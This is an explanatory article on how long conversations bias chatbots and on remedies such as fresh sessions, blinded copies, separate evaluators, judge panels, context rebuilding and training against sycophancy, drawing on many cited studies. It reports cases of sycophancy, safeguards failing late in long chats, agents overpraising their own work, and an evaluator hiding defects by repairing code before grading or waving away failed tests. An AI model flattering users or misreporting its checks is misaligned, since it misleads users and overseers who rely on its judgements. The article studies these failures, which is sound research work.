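OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that violates its safeguards many messages later. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, told Hill and Freedman that chatbots can have trouble noticing that a long conversation has become absurd and correcting course.

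OpenAI responded in part by announcing, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), that it would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, for instance when its software detected acute distress. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the switch is temporary, applies message by message and can happen in the middle of a chat. A different model then answers, but the switch itself doesn't remove the earlier conversation. Whether it helps depends on how well the second model resists the influence of a bad history, and models differed greatly in this in the replays.

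OpenAI also retrained its default model. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an October update to GPT-5 complied with the company's guidelines in 92% of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, up from 27% for the August version. The guidelines now include not affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be connected with distress. The company estimates that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a new set of challenging long conversations, but the accompanying chart covers only requests for suicide or self-harm instructions.

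These are large improvements on the company's own tests, which it scored automatically. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult mental health conversations found 39% fewer undesired replies. The baseline was a different model, so the two results don't conflict, but the clinicians' figure is the more useful one for judging what changed since Brooks's conversation. (Milton, like the lawsuit, identifies his chatbot as GPT-4o.)

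The most recent changes concern warning signs that build up slowly. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long test conversations improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. The company doesn't give the starting rates, so readers can't tell from these figures how often the model still fails.

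The same update introduced safety summaries, short notes that carry facts about serious risk from one chat to another for a limited time. They are meant to make the model use more of the history, because an earlier mention of suicide is evidence that should affect a later answer. Someone in Brooks's position needs the model to discount its own earlier claims. This is a different skill, and OpenAI's published tests don't measure it separately. The summaries currently cover only self-harm and harm to others, not questions about whether a mathematical discovery is real.

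## Trials of fresh sessions, blinded copies and separate judges

Allan Brooks's new chat with Gemini differed from his conversation with ChatGPT in several ways, which controlled trials can vary one at a time. A fresh session that holds the relevant facts gives the clean-context answer by definition, so most trials test whether that answer is good, usually by counting how many known mistakes a reviewer finds.

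### Reviewing the same work inside and outside its session

In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces of work in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Five errors were then planted in each piece, 150 in all. One error, for example, made a function for counting business days treat Saturday as a working day.

Opus 4.6 reviewed every piece under four conditions, three times each, which made 360 reviews. Song scored them with *F1*, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of a review's findings that match planted errors, and recall is the share of the planted errors that the review finds:

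F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a review reports four problems and two of them are planted errors, its precision is 50%, its recall is 40% and its F1 is 44%. A reviewer can't get a high F1 by flagging everything, because its precision would collapse. These are the average results, in percent:

| What the reviewer could see | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the work, in a fresh session | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
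| The conversation that produced the work | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| The work and the original request, in a fresh session | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
| The conversation and a first review | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |

The last row most closely matches a user asking for a second opinion in the same conversation. In that condition, a second look produced more false alarms and found fewer of the planted errors than a single review.

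In the first version of the paper, Song reported that the fresh session beat all three alternatives, but had tested only the first of the three runs. The fresh session scored 37.2% in that run, the only one in which it came first, and 25.0% and 23.7% in the other two. Song's revised version averages the runs and corrects for making three comparisons. The fresh session's advantage over the second same-session review is still statistically significant (p = 0.004, meaning that a gap this large would be very unlikely if the two conditions were equally good), although the two were level in the third run. Its advantages over the reviewer who saw the request (p = 0.057) and over a single same-session review (p = 0.26) are not significant.

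The revision also leaves out one run of the single same-session review. In that run, 92% of the error descriptions appear word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so Song could not confirm that they were the model's unedited output. The run scored 19.4%, compared with 25.7% and 28.6% for the other two. If Song had kept this run, all three advantages would have been statistically significant. Leaving it out was the right decision, but the remaining records have no raw model output to support them either.

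The trial has other weaknesses. The reviewer given only the work differed from the same-session reviewer in two ways, because it lacked both the earlier conversation and the original request. Many of the fresh-session reviews were in English, while the same-session reviews were in Korean. The scoring software compared the words of each finding with Korean descriptions of the errors, so it may have missed correct findings in English. It could also credit a finding that named the right line but the wrong problem, and it counted a real bug that nobody had planted as a false alarm.

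The origin of the errors may matter most. According to Song's logs, the model inserted them in separate sessions, so the same-session reviewer was looking for mistakes it had not made in that conversation. Khullar and colleagues found leniency mainly towards work a model had really produced, so a fresh session might help more with natural mistakes than it did with these inserted ones.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) describes a cleaner test, in which the same checking prompt runs on the same work both in the session that produced it and in a fresh context. The paper treats the benefit of a fresh context as a hypothesis, because a new session adds no evidence and can only change how the model processes what it has. Khullar and colleagues used a similar design for their patch ratings, and GPT-5 distinguished good patches from bad ones better in a new context.

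### Asking a blinded copy

A fresh session can still contain the detail that causes the bias, such as which side of a dispute is the user's. A *blinded copy* gets the question without that detail. Christian and Mazor found that telling GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B to ignore such details didn't work, so they gave both models a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy of the same model and returns the copy's reply.

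To benefit from the tool, a model has to decide to use it, write a prompt that leaves out the biasing detail, and then act on the reply. Nobody told the models to call the copy. The table shows how often they did so, in percent, when deciding on loans, scholarships and similar cases that mentioned a person's race and gender:

| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 |
| Do not discriminate | 0 | 1 |
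| Ignore race and gender | 24 | 30 |
| Answer as if you didn't know | 35 | 8 |

Even with the most suitable instruction, each model left the tool unused in at least 65% of cases.

The prompts the models wrote also leaked the person's race or gender. Under the last two instructions, GPT-4.1 never stated either one, but its pronouns revealed the gender in 33% and 18% of calls. Qwen's pronouns revealed it in 78% and 65%, and some of its prompts stated the race or gender outright. Other prompts described the case but left out the question, as though the copy could read the earlier conversation.

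In the disputes between two parties, Qwen almost never called the copy. GPT-4.1 called it in roughly 20% to 70% of cases, most often when it had no instruction to correct for anything. However, the prompts it wrote often left out information the copy needed.

Christian and Mazor therefore wrote correctly redacted prompts themselves and gave each model the answer that a copy of it had given to the redacted prompt. In the cases about race and gender, both models mostly adopted this blinded answer. Their final answers were closer to the blinded answers than under any of the instructions, and no significant bias for or against a group remained.

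For the disputes, the redacted prompts replaced "My side" and "Their side" with labels such as "Person D's side" and "Person Q's side". GPT-4.1 adopted the copy's verdict in 79% of cases, but it did so more readily when the verdict favoured the user (83%) than when it didn't (76%). Qwen's rates were 94% and 89%. (The paper gives Qwen's overall rate as 85%, which is impossible if all three figures cover the same cases.)

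The remaining bias toward the user is small on average. If the copy sided with the user in half of the disputes, GPT-4.1's rates imply that GPT-4.1 would side with the user in 53.5% of them (0.5 × 83% + 0.5 × 24%). But GPT-4.1 still overruled the copy in about a fifth of cases.

Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, because they saw the unbiased answer and overrode it. A simpler explanation is that each model combined the copy's verdict with its own bias towards the user. The model would then be more likely to accept a verdict that favoured the user, even without intending to flatter.

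Under either explanation, the bias returns when the original model makes the final decision. The café owner can avoid this by asking the redacted question in a fresh session and not taking the rating back to the old conversation for comment.

### Separate evaluators in coding agents

In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), a model drafts an answer, writes questions to check its facts, answers them and revises the draft. In one version, the model answers the questions without seeing the draft, so it can't simply repeat what it wrote. This separation improved results on all three kinds of task in the study. The model also tended to get a fact right more often when answering a single question about it than when writing a long passage.

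Developers of coding agents now often have a second agent check the first one's work. An engineer at Anthropic who built whole applications with Claude reports that agents praised their own work even when it was plainly mediocre. The engineer had a separate evaluator click through the running program, test its features and send back a list of faults.

Separation alone did not make the evaluator strict. In early runs it found real problems, decided they were minor and approved the work. The engineer checked its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions, repeating this for several rounds before the grades were reasonable. Even so, making a separate evaluator sceptical was much easier than making an agent critical of what it had just built.

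When the engineer asked for a program for making retro video games, a single agent produced one in which the game didn't respond to the controls. The full system produced a playable game, at more than 20 times the cost. This is one example, and the full system also had a planning agent and worked in stages, so the improvement can't be attributed to the evaluator alone. With the newer Claude Opus 4.6, the evaluator was unnecessary for tasks the builder could already do reliably, but it still caught missing features in harder ones.

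*The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports other failures in an evaluator running on the model Qwen-Plus. It sometimes repaired the code before grading it, which hid the defects. It sometimes ran the project's existing tests when it should have written its own, or argued that a failed test didn't matter because the program's behaviour was acceptable. The evaluator had not written the code, so bias toward its own work can't explain why it dismissed failed tests.

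The most recent large trial, *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), had ten models review finished code without knowing who had written it. The models included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and each judged 2,180 implementations. Half were wrong, and each wrong one had a correct counterpart by the same author for the same request. The reviewers were right only 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Seven accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The other three, all from OpenAI, were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

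The wrong implementations were hard cases for reviewers. An agent had tested each one and submitted it as finished, so the agent had probably already fixed the most obvious mistakes. Reviewers might do better on a typical first draft, but users most need a second judge for the mistakes the author has missed.

Outside information helped more than another opinion. Cuadron and Gupta also gave the agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the code from the one before, with a new conversation for every request. On average, the agents completed 51% of the chains. They completed 59% when the software followed each failed request with a message that verification had failed and allowed one attempt at a repair. Restarting on the same faulty code without this message didn't help. The message contained almost no detail, but it was based on hidden tests, so the agent learned from it that the code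 was faulty, which neither it nor a fresh copy could work out reliably.

Telling the model once which tests had failed helped about as much as rejecting its work three times without giving details. False alarms did little damage by themselves. When the researchers rejected correct work at random, it was still correct after about 98% of the unnecessary repair rounds.

*VeriHarness* (2026) explains how a checker running on the same model can still find something new by concentrating on one claim at a time, comparing attempts that disagree, looking up a source or redoing a calculation. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) describes an evaluator that runs outside the agent's session and reads the project's database, version history and web traffic directly. An evaluator that reads only the transcript can see the agent's claim that the numbers improved, but can't check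 it. For the café, a session that looks up rents for nearby premises could correct a mistake that fresh sessions might keep repeating if they only gave opinions.

### Copies that repeat a mistake

A fresh copy has no earlier conversation to influence it, but it has the same *weights*, the numbers set in training that determine how a model responds. It may accept a wrong answer because it would have given the same one. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on questions about medical images. Each model answered the questions, then judged in a fresh context whether the answers were correct. The judges accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers.

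The researchers then had every model judge the wrong answers of all six, without saying which model had written them. All six accepted their own errors more readily than other models' errors. This held after a statistical adjustment for how lenient each judge was and how readily judges in general accepted each model's errors. The odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high for a model's own errors. At those odds, a judge that accepts half of other models' comparable errors would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

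The judges might have favoured whatever answer they were shown, so Jin and colleagues also hid the wrong answer and asked the model to solve the question again. In 79.0% of cases it made the same error or a compatible one. The model often misread the image the same way both times, which a fresh context would not fix.

A narrower check worked better. The researchers identified a visible feature that would distinguish the proposed answer from an alternative, then had a fresh copy look for that feature without seeing either answer. The copy's observation decided the verdict. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers the judges had accepted, but also overturned 12.1% of the right ones.

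Khullar and colleagues found that a model judging in a new context showed hardly any extra leniency towards its own patches. Their result may differ from that of Jin and colleagues because the latter tested much smaller models on images, where judgment depends mostly on what the model sees.

When a model accepts its own errors, this can look like self-preference. Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may actually be better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers and found that much of the preference coincided with better performance. Harmful self-preference, where a judge prefers its own wrong answer, persisted mainly on questions where the judge performed poorly.

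Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, doubt that even this is favouritism. A judge that can't solve a question will often fail to recognise the right answer, whoever wrote the wrong one. They therefore repeated each comparison with another model's wrong answer in place of the judge's own. They counted only the judge's extra support for its own answer as self-preference.

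About half of the earlier findings lost their statistical significance under this test. On reading comprehension questions, Llama 4 Scout had chosen its own wrong answer with a probability of 35.3%, but only 6.5 percentage points of this was extra support. More remained for some models, such as Gemma 2 9B, which kept 22.9 of its 43.5 points on a set of open-ended instructions. The evidence on whether longer reasoning helps is mixed. The 2025 study found that it reduced harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found little sign of this.

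Choosing another model from the same company may not avoid the problem. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites studies in which judges favoured models from their own family, or models that behave like them.

### What a different model adds

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had models from other companies review the same 30 pieces of work. One fresh review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 planted errors (56.7%), while two fresh reviews by Opus 4.6 found 64 (42.7%).

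GPT-5.4 might simply be the better reviewer. On the pieces with complete records, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. A weaker outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored no higher than Opus 4.6 did when reviewing its own work in the same session.

The overlap between reviews is more informative about fresh sessions. On average, two fresh reviews by Opus 4.6 shared 52% of the errors that either found. A fresh review and a same-session review shared 60%, so moving to a new session made no obvious difference to which errors the model noticed. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 overlapped less, at 46%. These percentages also depend on how many errors each reviewer finds, and the trial has the same weaknesses as the one it extends.

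An outside model also makes its own mistakes. Some of the false alarms were reports that a tool or feature didn't exist, apparently because the reviewers' training data didn't cover it.

Results from other tasks have the same ambiguity. In *PROVE* (2026), which concerns answers about medical images, GPT-5.4 reached an AUROC of 0.821 when checking other models' answers, while models checking their own averaged 0.726. But GPT-5.4 reached 0.801 on its own answers, and the other models reached about 0.65 on theirs, so much of the gain may come from using a better checker. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at finding errors in its own mathematical solutions, but Claude Sonnet 4 marked nearly everything as correct regardless of which model wrote it. Switching judges to avoid a model's blind spots therefore helps little if the new judge is more lenient.

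### How many opinions a panel is worth

The café owner might open five fresh sessions and take comfort when all five agree. How much comfort is justified depends on how strongly their errors are correlated. Suppose that n judges each rate a plan with an error of variance σ², and that any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their average rating is:

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

With independent errors, the average of m judges has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

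m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Kish's formula, mentioned earlier, gives the effective number of independent judges, m. For five judges with a correlation ρ of 0.6, m is 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5. Adding judges soon stops helping, because m can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is about 1.7. Extra sessions average out the chance variation between replies, but not the errors that all the copies share.

The figure of 0.6 is only an example, but measured correlations are not far from it:

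- *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product descriptions. The errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. The whole panel was worth about 2.6 independent judges.
- *RoPoLL* (2026) found average correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 among 13 judges, with the highest value on data whose reference ratings came from GPT-4.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared 568 forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, so the three were worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Earlier research on human forecasters had found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

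Using models from different companies helped in the first of these studies, but it doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the three pairs of judges with the most strongly correlated errors all came from different companies, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. Writing out their reasoning first made the nine judges' errors more alike, raising the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong on 9.1% of the items. Independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never be wrong when they all agreed.

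Some of those errors are debatable, because the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen and many of the items were ambiguous. Legal questions leave less room for debate. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. Voting can still help, as the panel in *SynthAVE* beat each of its members. It works best when the members' errors differ, but a user normally can't see whether they do.

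Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models more often gave the same wrong answers.

### Framing that survives in a summary

Someone who starts a new session has to explain the matter again, and will often do so in terms learned from the old conversation. The café owner might write:

> I'm about to open a café, and after weeks of work the plan is really strong. The location is inspired, the rent is a realistic $4,000 a month, and we expect sales of $15,000 a month despite two other cafés on the street. Please give the plan a neutral rating from 1 to 10.

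A blinded version would be:

> Someone is considering opening a café. The rent would be $4,000 a month, and they forecast sales of $15,000 a month. There are two other cafés on the street. Rate the plan from 1 to 10.

Both prompts contain the same figures and the same fact about competitors. The first also includes whose plan it is, how committed they are, and the earlier conversation's verdicts that the plan is strong, the location inspired and the rent realistic. A new session given the first prompt therefore receives the conclusions of the eighty friendly turns without the turns themselves.

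Parts of this difference have known effects. The label "My side" alone shifted GPT-4.1's verdicts in the disputes, and in tests by Dubois and colleagues, confident statements led to more sycophancy than questions did. Neither result shows how many points the first café prompt would add, because a whole summary changes several things at once.

A summary also leaves out some of the conversation. If the old conversation hardly mentioned the two other cafés, the owner may not think to include them, and removing the adjectives from the first prompt wouldn't add them. Asking the old session to write the summary doesn't avoid this, because the model would still have all eighty turns in its context. When Ding and colleagues replaced older turns with a summary, the drift they were measuring did not reliably disappear.

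Stored memory can bring the framing back even when the user writes a careful prompt. If a stored profile like those Jain and colleagues tested mentioned the café, it would let the model link "someone" in the blinded prompt to the person asking. To prevent this, the owner would have to switch memory off or use a temporary chat that doesn't draw on it.

### Facts lost by starting afresh

A new session also loses information the judge needs. For example, a reviewer who doesn't know that the landlord has already agreed to six months without rent may reject the plan over a problem that no longer exists. When Huang and colleagues deleted everything before the latest message, replies got worse.

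Anthropic's engineer had the same problem with coding agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as its context filled, and compaction, which summarises the older turns, didn't prevent this. A full reset starts the next agent with an empty context, so a handoff document has to contain everything that agent needs. Resets were worth the extra cost and delay with Sonnet 4.5. The problem largely disappeared with Claude Opus 4.5, and the engineer dropped the resets.

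In Song's trials, withholding the original request did not noticeably lower scores. Opus 4.6 scored 28.6% with only the work and 23.8% when it also saw the request, and GPT-5.4 scored about 32% either way. But a reader can find many of the planted errors from the work alone, such as a wrong line of code or a contradiction. A business plan depends much more on facts outside the document, so these results don't justify withholding the budget or the lease from a reviewer.

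One kind of error is also easier for a user to notice than the other. If the reply is wrongly based on rent being due from the first month, the owner can see the mistake and correct it. But the owner can't tell from a rating alone that it is two points too high because the prompt described the location as inspired. This favours starting with a sparse prompt and adding facts, with a new session for each version so that no history builds up.

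Suppose the plan's score averages 4 over several sessions, and 7 when the prompt mentions the owner's eleven years of running cafés on the street. The owner then knows that three of the seven points come from mentioning that experience, and can ask someone who knows the trade how much weight it deserves.

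## Editing the history or training the model to resist it

Two other remedies don't require a fresh session. Software can edit the history before the model reads it, or a developer can train the model so that a bad history affects its answers less.

### Deciding what to cut

Software can remove some messages, have a model rewrite the conversation, or replace old turns with a summary. In each case, someone has to decide what counts as contamination. The simplest rule is to delete every assistant reply, but this fails when the user refers to something the assistant wrote.

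System 2 Attention, which Jason Weston and Sainbayar Sukhbaatar proposed in 2023, has a model rewrite its input before answering, leaving out material that might bias it. The model therefore has to identify the biasing material while reading it.

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) describes AC3, a method that treats the user's messages as the authority on what the task is. Before the assistant replies, a separate model, the analyzer, reads only the system instructions and the user's messages and writes a statement of what the user wants. It then reads the whole conversation and notes where the assistant's work fits that statement and where it doesn't. If it finds a problem, the software replaces the conversation with the statement, the earlier work the analyzer judged correct, and the user's latest message. A milder version leaves the conversation in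 place and adds the analyzer's notes.

This rule works well when an assistant has misunderstood a request. It works less well for flattery, because the café owner probably supplied much of the enthusiasm. The analyzer is instructed to consolidate what the user says, so if the owner called the location inspired, the statement could well include that praise.

The researchers tested AC3 on the piece-by-piece tasks created by Laban and colleagues. They replayed conversations up to the last turn, and GPT-5-mini then wrote the final answer. These are its scores, in percent:

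| What the model read | Maths | Python | Database queries | Function calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 60.0 | 15.8 | 4.0 | 34.8 |
| Conversation without assistant replies | 85.0 | 73.7 | 32.0 | 82.6 |
| Full conversation and the analyzer's notes | 80.0 | 52.6 | 32.0 | 47.8 |
| Rebuilt context | 80.0 | 64.4 | 38.7 | 61.3 |

These gains are larger than a typical user would see, because the researchers tested about 20 to 25 tasks of each kind, chosen because the model usually failed them. On all 107 database tasks, GPT-5.4-mini scored 56.1% with the full conversation, 69.2% without the assistant's replies and 75.7% with a rebuilt context. It scored 94.4% when given the complete task at once, so rebuilding the context closed about half of the gap.

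The maths result may come from the analyzer revealing answers rather than from better context. In a larger run with three other models, 47% of the analyzer's outputs on maths problems contained the answer, and rebuilding made no detectable difference on the remaining problems. On Python and database tasks, the analyzer's outputs almost never contained the answer, and rebuilding still improved results.

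AC3 helped less reliably when the assistant's replies contained something the task needed. On real chats, a GPT-5-mini judge preferred replies from the rebuilt context to replies from the full history 84% of the time. But when four judges compared rebuilding with deleting the assistant's replies on a smaller set of chats, only GPT-5-mini preferred rebuilding. In a customer service test where the assistant had to look things up with tools, deletion reduced the success rate to zero because it erased the tool results. AC3's success rate didn't fall to zero, but no version of it did better than leaving the conversation unedited.

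AC3 also removes good passages along with bad ones. When the researchers planted a false statement in the assistant's replies, rebuilding removed it in 123 of 126 conversations. But in a separate test on 66 passages the assistant had written itself, rebuilding kept only 5 and lost all the ones that had been helping. The improvement came from restating the task in the user's terms. In the café conversation, rebuilding might remove the letter to the landlord along with the praise.

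### An editor that reads the old replies

The analyzer did much worse when it could see the assistant's replies while working out what the user wanted. With the milder version of AC3, accuracy fell from 80% to 40% on maths, from 53% to 11% on Python and from 32% to 8% on database queries. On maths and Python, these scores were lower than those without an analyzer.

The researchers then let the analyzer see everything but told it to record who had said what and to treat the assistant's ideas as hypotheses. The analyzer scored 40% on maths, compared with 80% when they hid the replies, and it also did worse on the other two tasks. As with reset requests, telling a model to discount text worked less well than removing it. Each of these figures comes from a small number of conversations, as few as seven in some comparisons.

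Lin and colleagues got a better result by giving a helper model the complete conversation, including the assistant's replies, and having it write a single consolidated request for Qwen3-8B. With another Qwen3-8B as the helper, accuracy on maths problems given piece by piece rose from 65.9% to 79.6%. Replacing the assistant's replies with bland acknowledgements did slightly better, at 80.6%. With a smaller helper, Qwen3-4B, accuracy reached only 68.0%.

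An editor can therefore read a contaminated history and still write a useful request, at least for school maths. The AC3 researchers selected conversations that models usually failed, so the earlier replies may have been more misleading than usual. The editor's quality also seems to matter a lot.

### Summaries written by the same model

Coding agents already summarise their histories when they run out of context space. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), OpenAI's Codex does this automatically and warns users that repeated summarising can make the model less accurate.

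The model that writes the summary has just read the conversation that may have misled it. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) reproduces a summarising prompt, which it labels as Anthropic's. The model is told that it wrote the transcript and should include anything that would help it continue, such as the current state and next steps, but it isn't told to assess whether the earlier work was any good.

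Summaries can also turn guesses into facts. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) found that agents working from summaries answered more readily but less accurately. Among 15 failures the researchers examined, one kind of error was a summary that stated something ambiguous as definite. Summaries can lose details too. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) placed 20 project requirements in an 88-turn conversation and summarised it repeatedly. The summaries lost requirements, and the model used its usual defaults instead without expressing any doubt. For the café, "the landlord might waive six months' rent" could become "six months rent-free", and the owner's spending limit could be left out.

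*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* tests whether summaries carry mistakes forward. A model summarised each database conversation after every turn, with instructions to preserve its content. Accuracy with the summaries was 53.3% in one run and 47.7% in another, compared with 56.1% for the full conversation. None of the 340 summaries pointed out an error by the assistant. This is unsurprising because the instructions didn't ask the model to point out errors, but ordinary requests for summaries don't either.

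That test covered mistakes in a task, and Ding and colleagues' test of summaries covered how a model talks about itself. Neither measured whether an inflated rating stays inflated after the conversation is summarized.

### Training on the model's own clean-context behaviour

Lin and colleagues also tried to make editing unnecessary. Their method, Canonical-Context On-Policy Distillation, trains a model at the end of a messy conversation to behave as it would with a clean prompt. *Distillation* means training one model to match another's outputs, and *on-policy* means that the training uses text the trained model writes itself. Both models here start as the same Qwen3-8B:

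1. The researchers split a school maths problem into pieces. One copy of Qwen3-8B plays a user who reveals them one at a time, and another replies after each piece, often guessing too early.
2. Once the user has revealed everything, the copy in training, called the student, reads the conversation and writes a final answer.
3. A frozen copy, called the teacher, reads the original problem in one clean prompt, followed by the student's answer so far. At each token, it gives its own probabilities for what should come next. It never writes an answer itself.
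4. The software adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

The quantity that training reduces is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence over the T tokens of the student's answer:

L = (1/T) × Σ D( student given h and the answer so far ‖ teacher given c and the answer so far )

As before, h is the conversation and c is the clean prompt. Suppose the student is solving the snowball problem and has written "Jay needs". Misled by an early guess, it gives "three" a probability of 0.7 and "five" 0.3, while the teacher gives them 0.05 and 0.95. The divergence at that token is 1.50. If training moves the student to 0.1 and 0.9, it falls to 0.02. (These numbers are invented.)

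The student's own text matters because a misled model often starts an answer badly and has to learn to continue from there. When the researchers instead trained the model to reproduce finished answers to the same conversations, its accuracy on maths problems revealed piece by piece stayed at 65.9%. They trained the student only on the final answer, because a teacher that had seen the whole problem would otherwise teach it to act on facts the user hadn't revealed yet.

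Training raised accuracy on maths problems given piece by piece from 65.9% to 82.5%, while accuracy with the clean prompt stayed at 90.2%. This closed about two thirds of the gap between the two. Training did only slightly better than replacing the earlier replies with acknowledgements, but it doesn't require anyone to edit the conversation.

Instructions added little by comparison. Having the untrained model restate the current goal before each reply raised its accuracy to 72.8%, but the same instruction lowered the trained model's accuracy to 79.6%. Lin and colleagues suggest that a wrong restatement may become another misleading reply in the history.

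The training used only maths, but it also helped with other tasks. These are Qwen3-8B's scores before and after training:

| Task | Clean prompt, before | Clean prompt, after | Piece by piece, before | Piece by piece, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 90.2 | 90.2 | 65.9 | 82.5 |
| Python | 70.4 | 75.5 | 33.2 | 49.4 |
| Function calls | 97.0 | 98.0 | 58.0 | 83.7 |
| Database queries | 88.0 | 85.1 | 54.3 | 70.0 |
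| Describing a table | 38.3 | 37.4 | 23.8 | 29.4 |
| Summarising documents | 15.4 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 14.4 |

The gain on summarising could be due to chance. Rewarding the model for correct maths answers, a more common kind of training, raised its maths score to 74.8% but did not help overall on the other tasks. The benefit also varies by model. On piece-by-piece maths, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 46.5% to 53.5%, and Qwen3-4B only from 55.2% to 56.9%. However, Qwen3-4B gained about 16 points on average on the other tasks.

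Training also protected the model against wrong answers that the researchers inserted into otherwise complete problems. Accuracy rose from 33.0% to 89.3% when an assistant turn contained a wrong solution, and from 63.1% to 88.3% when the user's message contained a wrong hint, even though the training conversations were not built around false hints from users.

### Hints that happen to be right

All the answers inserted in that test were wrong, so it can't show what the trained model does with a correct one. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) tests this for consistency training, which Irpan and colleagues used to reduce the influence of leading questions. One form of consistency training teaches the model to give the same answer with a hint, such as "I believe the answer is B", as it gave without one. Another makes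 the model's internal activations resemble those it had without the hint.

Gupta and colleagues applied four such methods to Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, and all four made the models follow wrong hints less often. But on questions the models couldn't answer by themselves, correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones, so the models had learned to give hints less weight rather than to tell correct hints from wrong ones.

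If independence means giving the same answer as in a clean context, a model isn't at fault for ignoring a correct hint, since a bare hint contains no evidence. But training a model to ignore hints may also teach it to ignore evidence. The models that Ma and colleagues trained to resist pushback also made less use of reference notes. Gupta and colleagues tried making one training method account for whether the hint was correct, but this mostly made the method less effective on wrong hints.

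The protection also depended on where the hint appeared. In training, the hint always came before the question. When the researchers moved it to the end of the prompt, two of the methods reduced the models' tendency to follow wrong hints by less than a tenth. A developer who trains on one kind of contaminated conversation should therefore test on others, with the misleading content in different places.

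Training a model to be consistent can also preserve its existing faults. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) notes that researchers have used such training against persona drift, but that it can worsen misbehaviour a model already has. Gupta and colleagues cite an experiment in which sycophantic models became more sycophantic.

### A fresh reply as a standard for training

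Most of these experiments use questions with known answers. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) uses ratings, which are closer to what the café owner wants. A user submits a poem or a mathematical solution, says they like or dislike it, and asks for feedback with a score from 1 to 5.

Praise alone doesn't show that a reply is sycophantic, since the poem may be good. The grader therefore rewrites the request without the user's opinion and sends it to a fresh instance of the model being evaluated. It then compares the two replies and scores, from 0 to 4, how far the original reply shifted towards or away from what the user wanted to hear.

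The fresh reply affects training only through a score. Gaebler and colleagues prepare several candidate replies to each request, including one for each possible rating, and calculate a reward for each candidate:

reward = base reward − β × σ × (movement towards the user + movement away from the user)

The base reward covers qualities such as accuracy and helpfulness, σ adjusts the scale, and β sets the size of the penalty. The researchers then train the model on the candidate with the highest reward. For example, if the fresh instance rates a poem 3 and the user loves it, the penalty applies to a reply that flatters the user with a 5 or is contrarian and gives a 1. With a large enough β, the model learns from the reply that gives a 3.

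In Lin and colleagues' method, the teacher guides every token. Here the comparison only helps choose which finished reply the model should imitate, so that reply can be worded quite differently from the fresh one.

The researchers measured the average difference between ratings of the same work when the user liked it and when the user disliked it. Larger penalties reduced this difference substantially in all three models they trained. The difference also shrank for written arguments, although the training had used only poems and mathematical solutions. Some of it remained, partly because the grading was imprecise.

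Like Bhalla and Gligorić's score, this measure only compares answers given under two opposite opinions with each other. The penalty does compare each candidate with a fresh reply, but the reported results don't include how far the trained models' ratings were from ratings given without the user's opinion.

The model being trained also did the grading, and it had to decide which details of each request were relevant. That is fairly easy when the opinion is a single sentence, such as "I really like this essay", but it would be much harder if a café owner's opinion were mixed into eighty turns of facts about the café.

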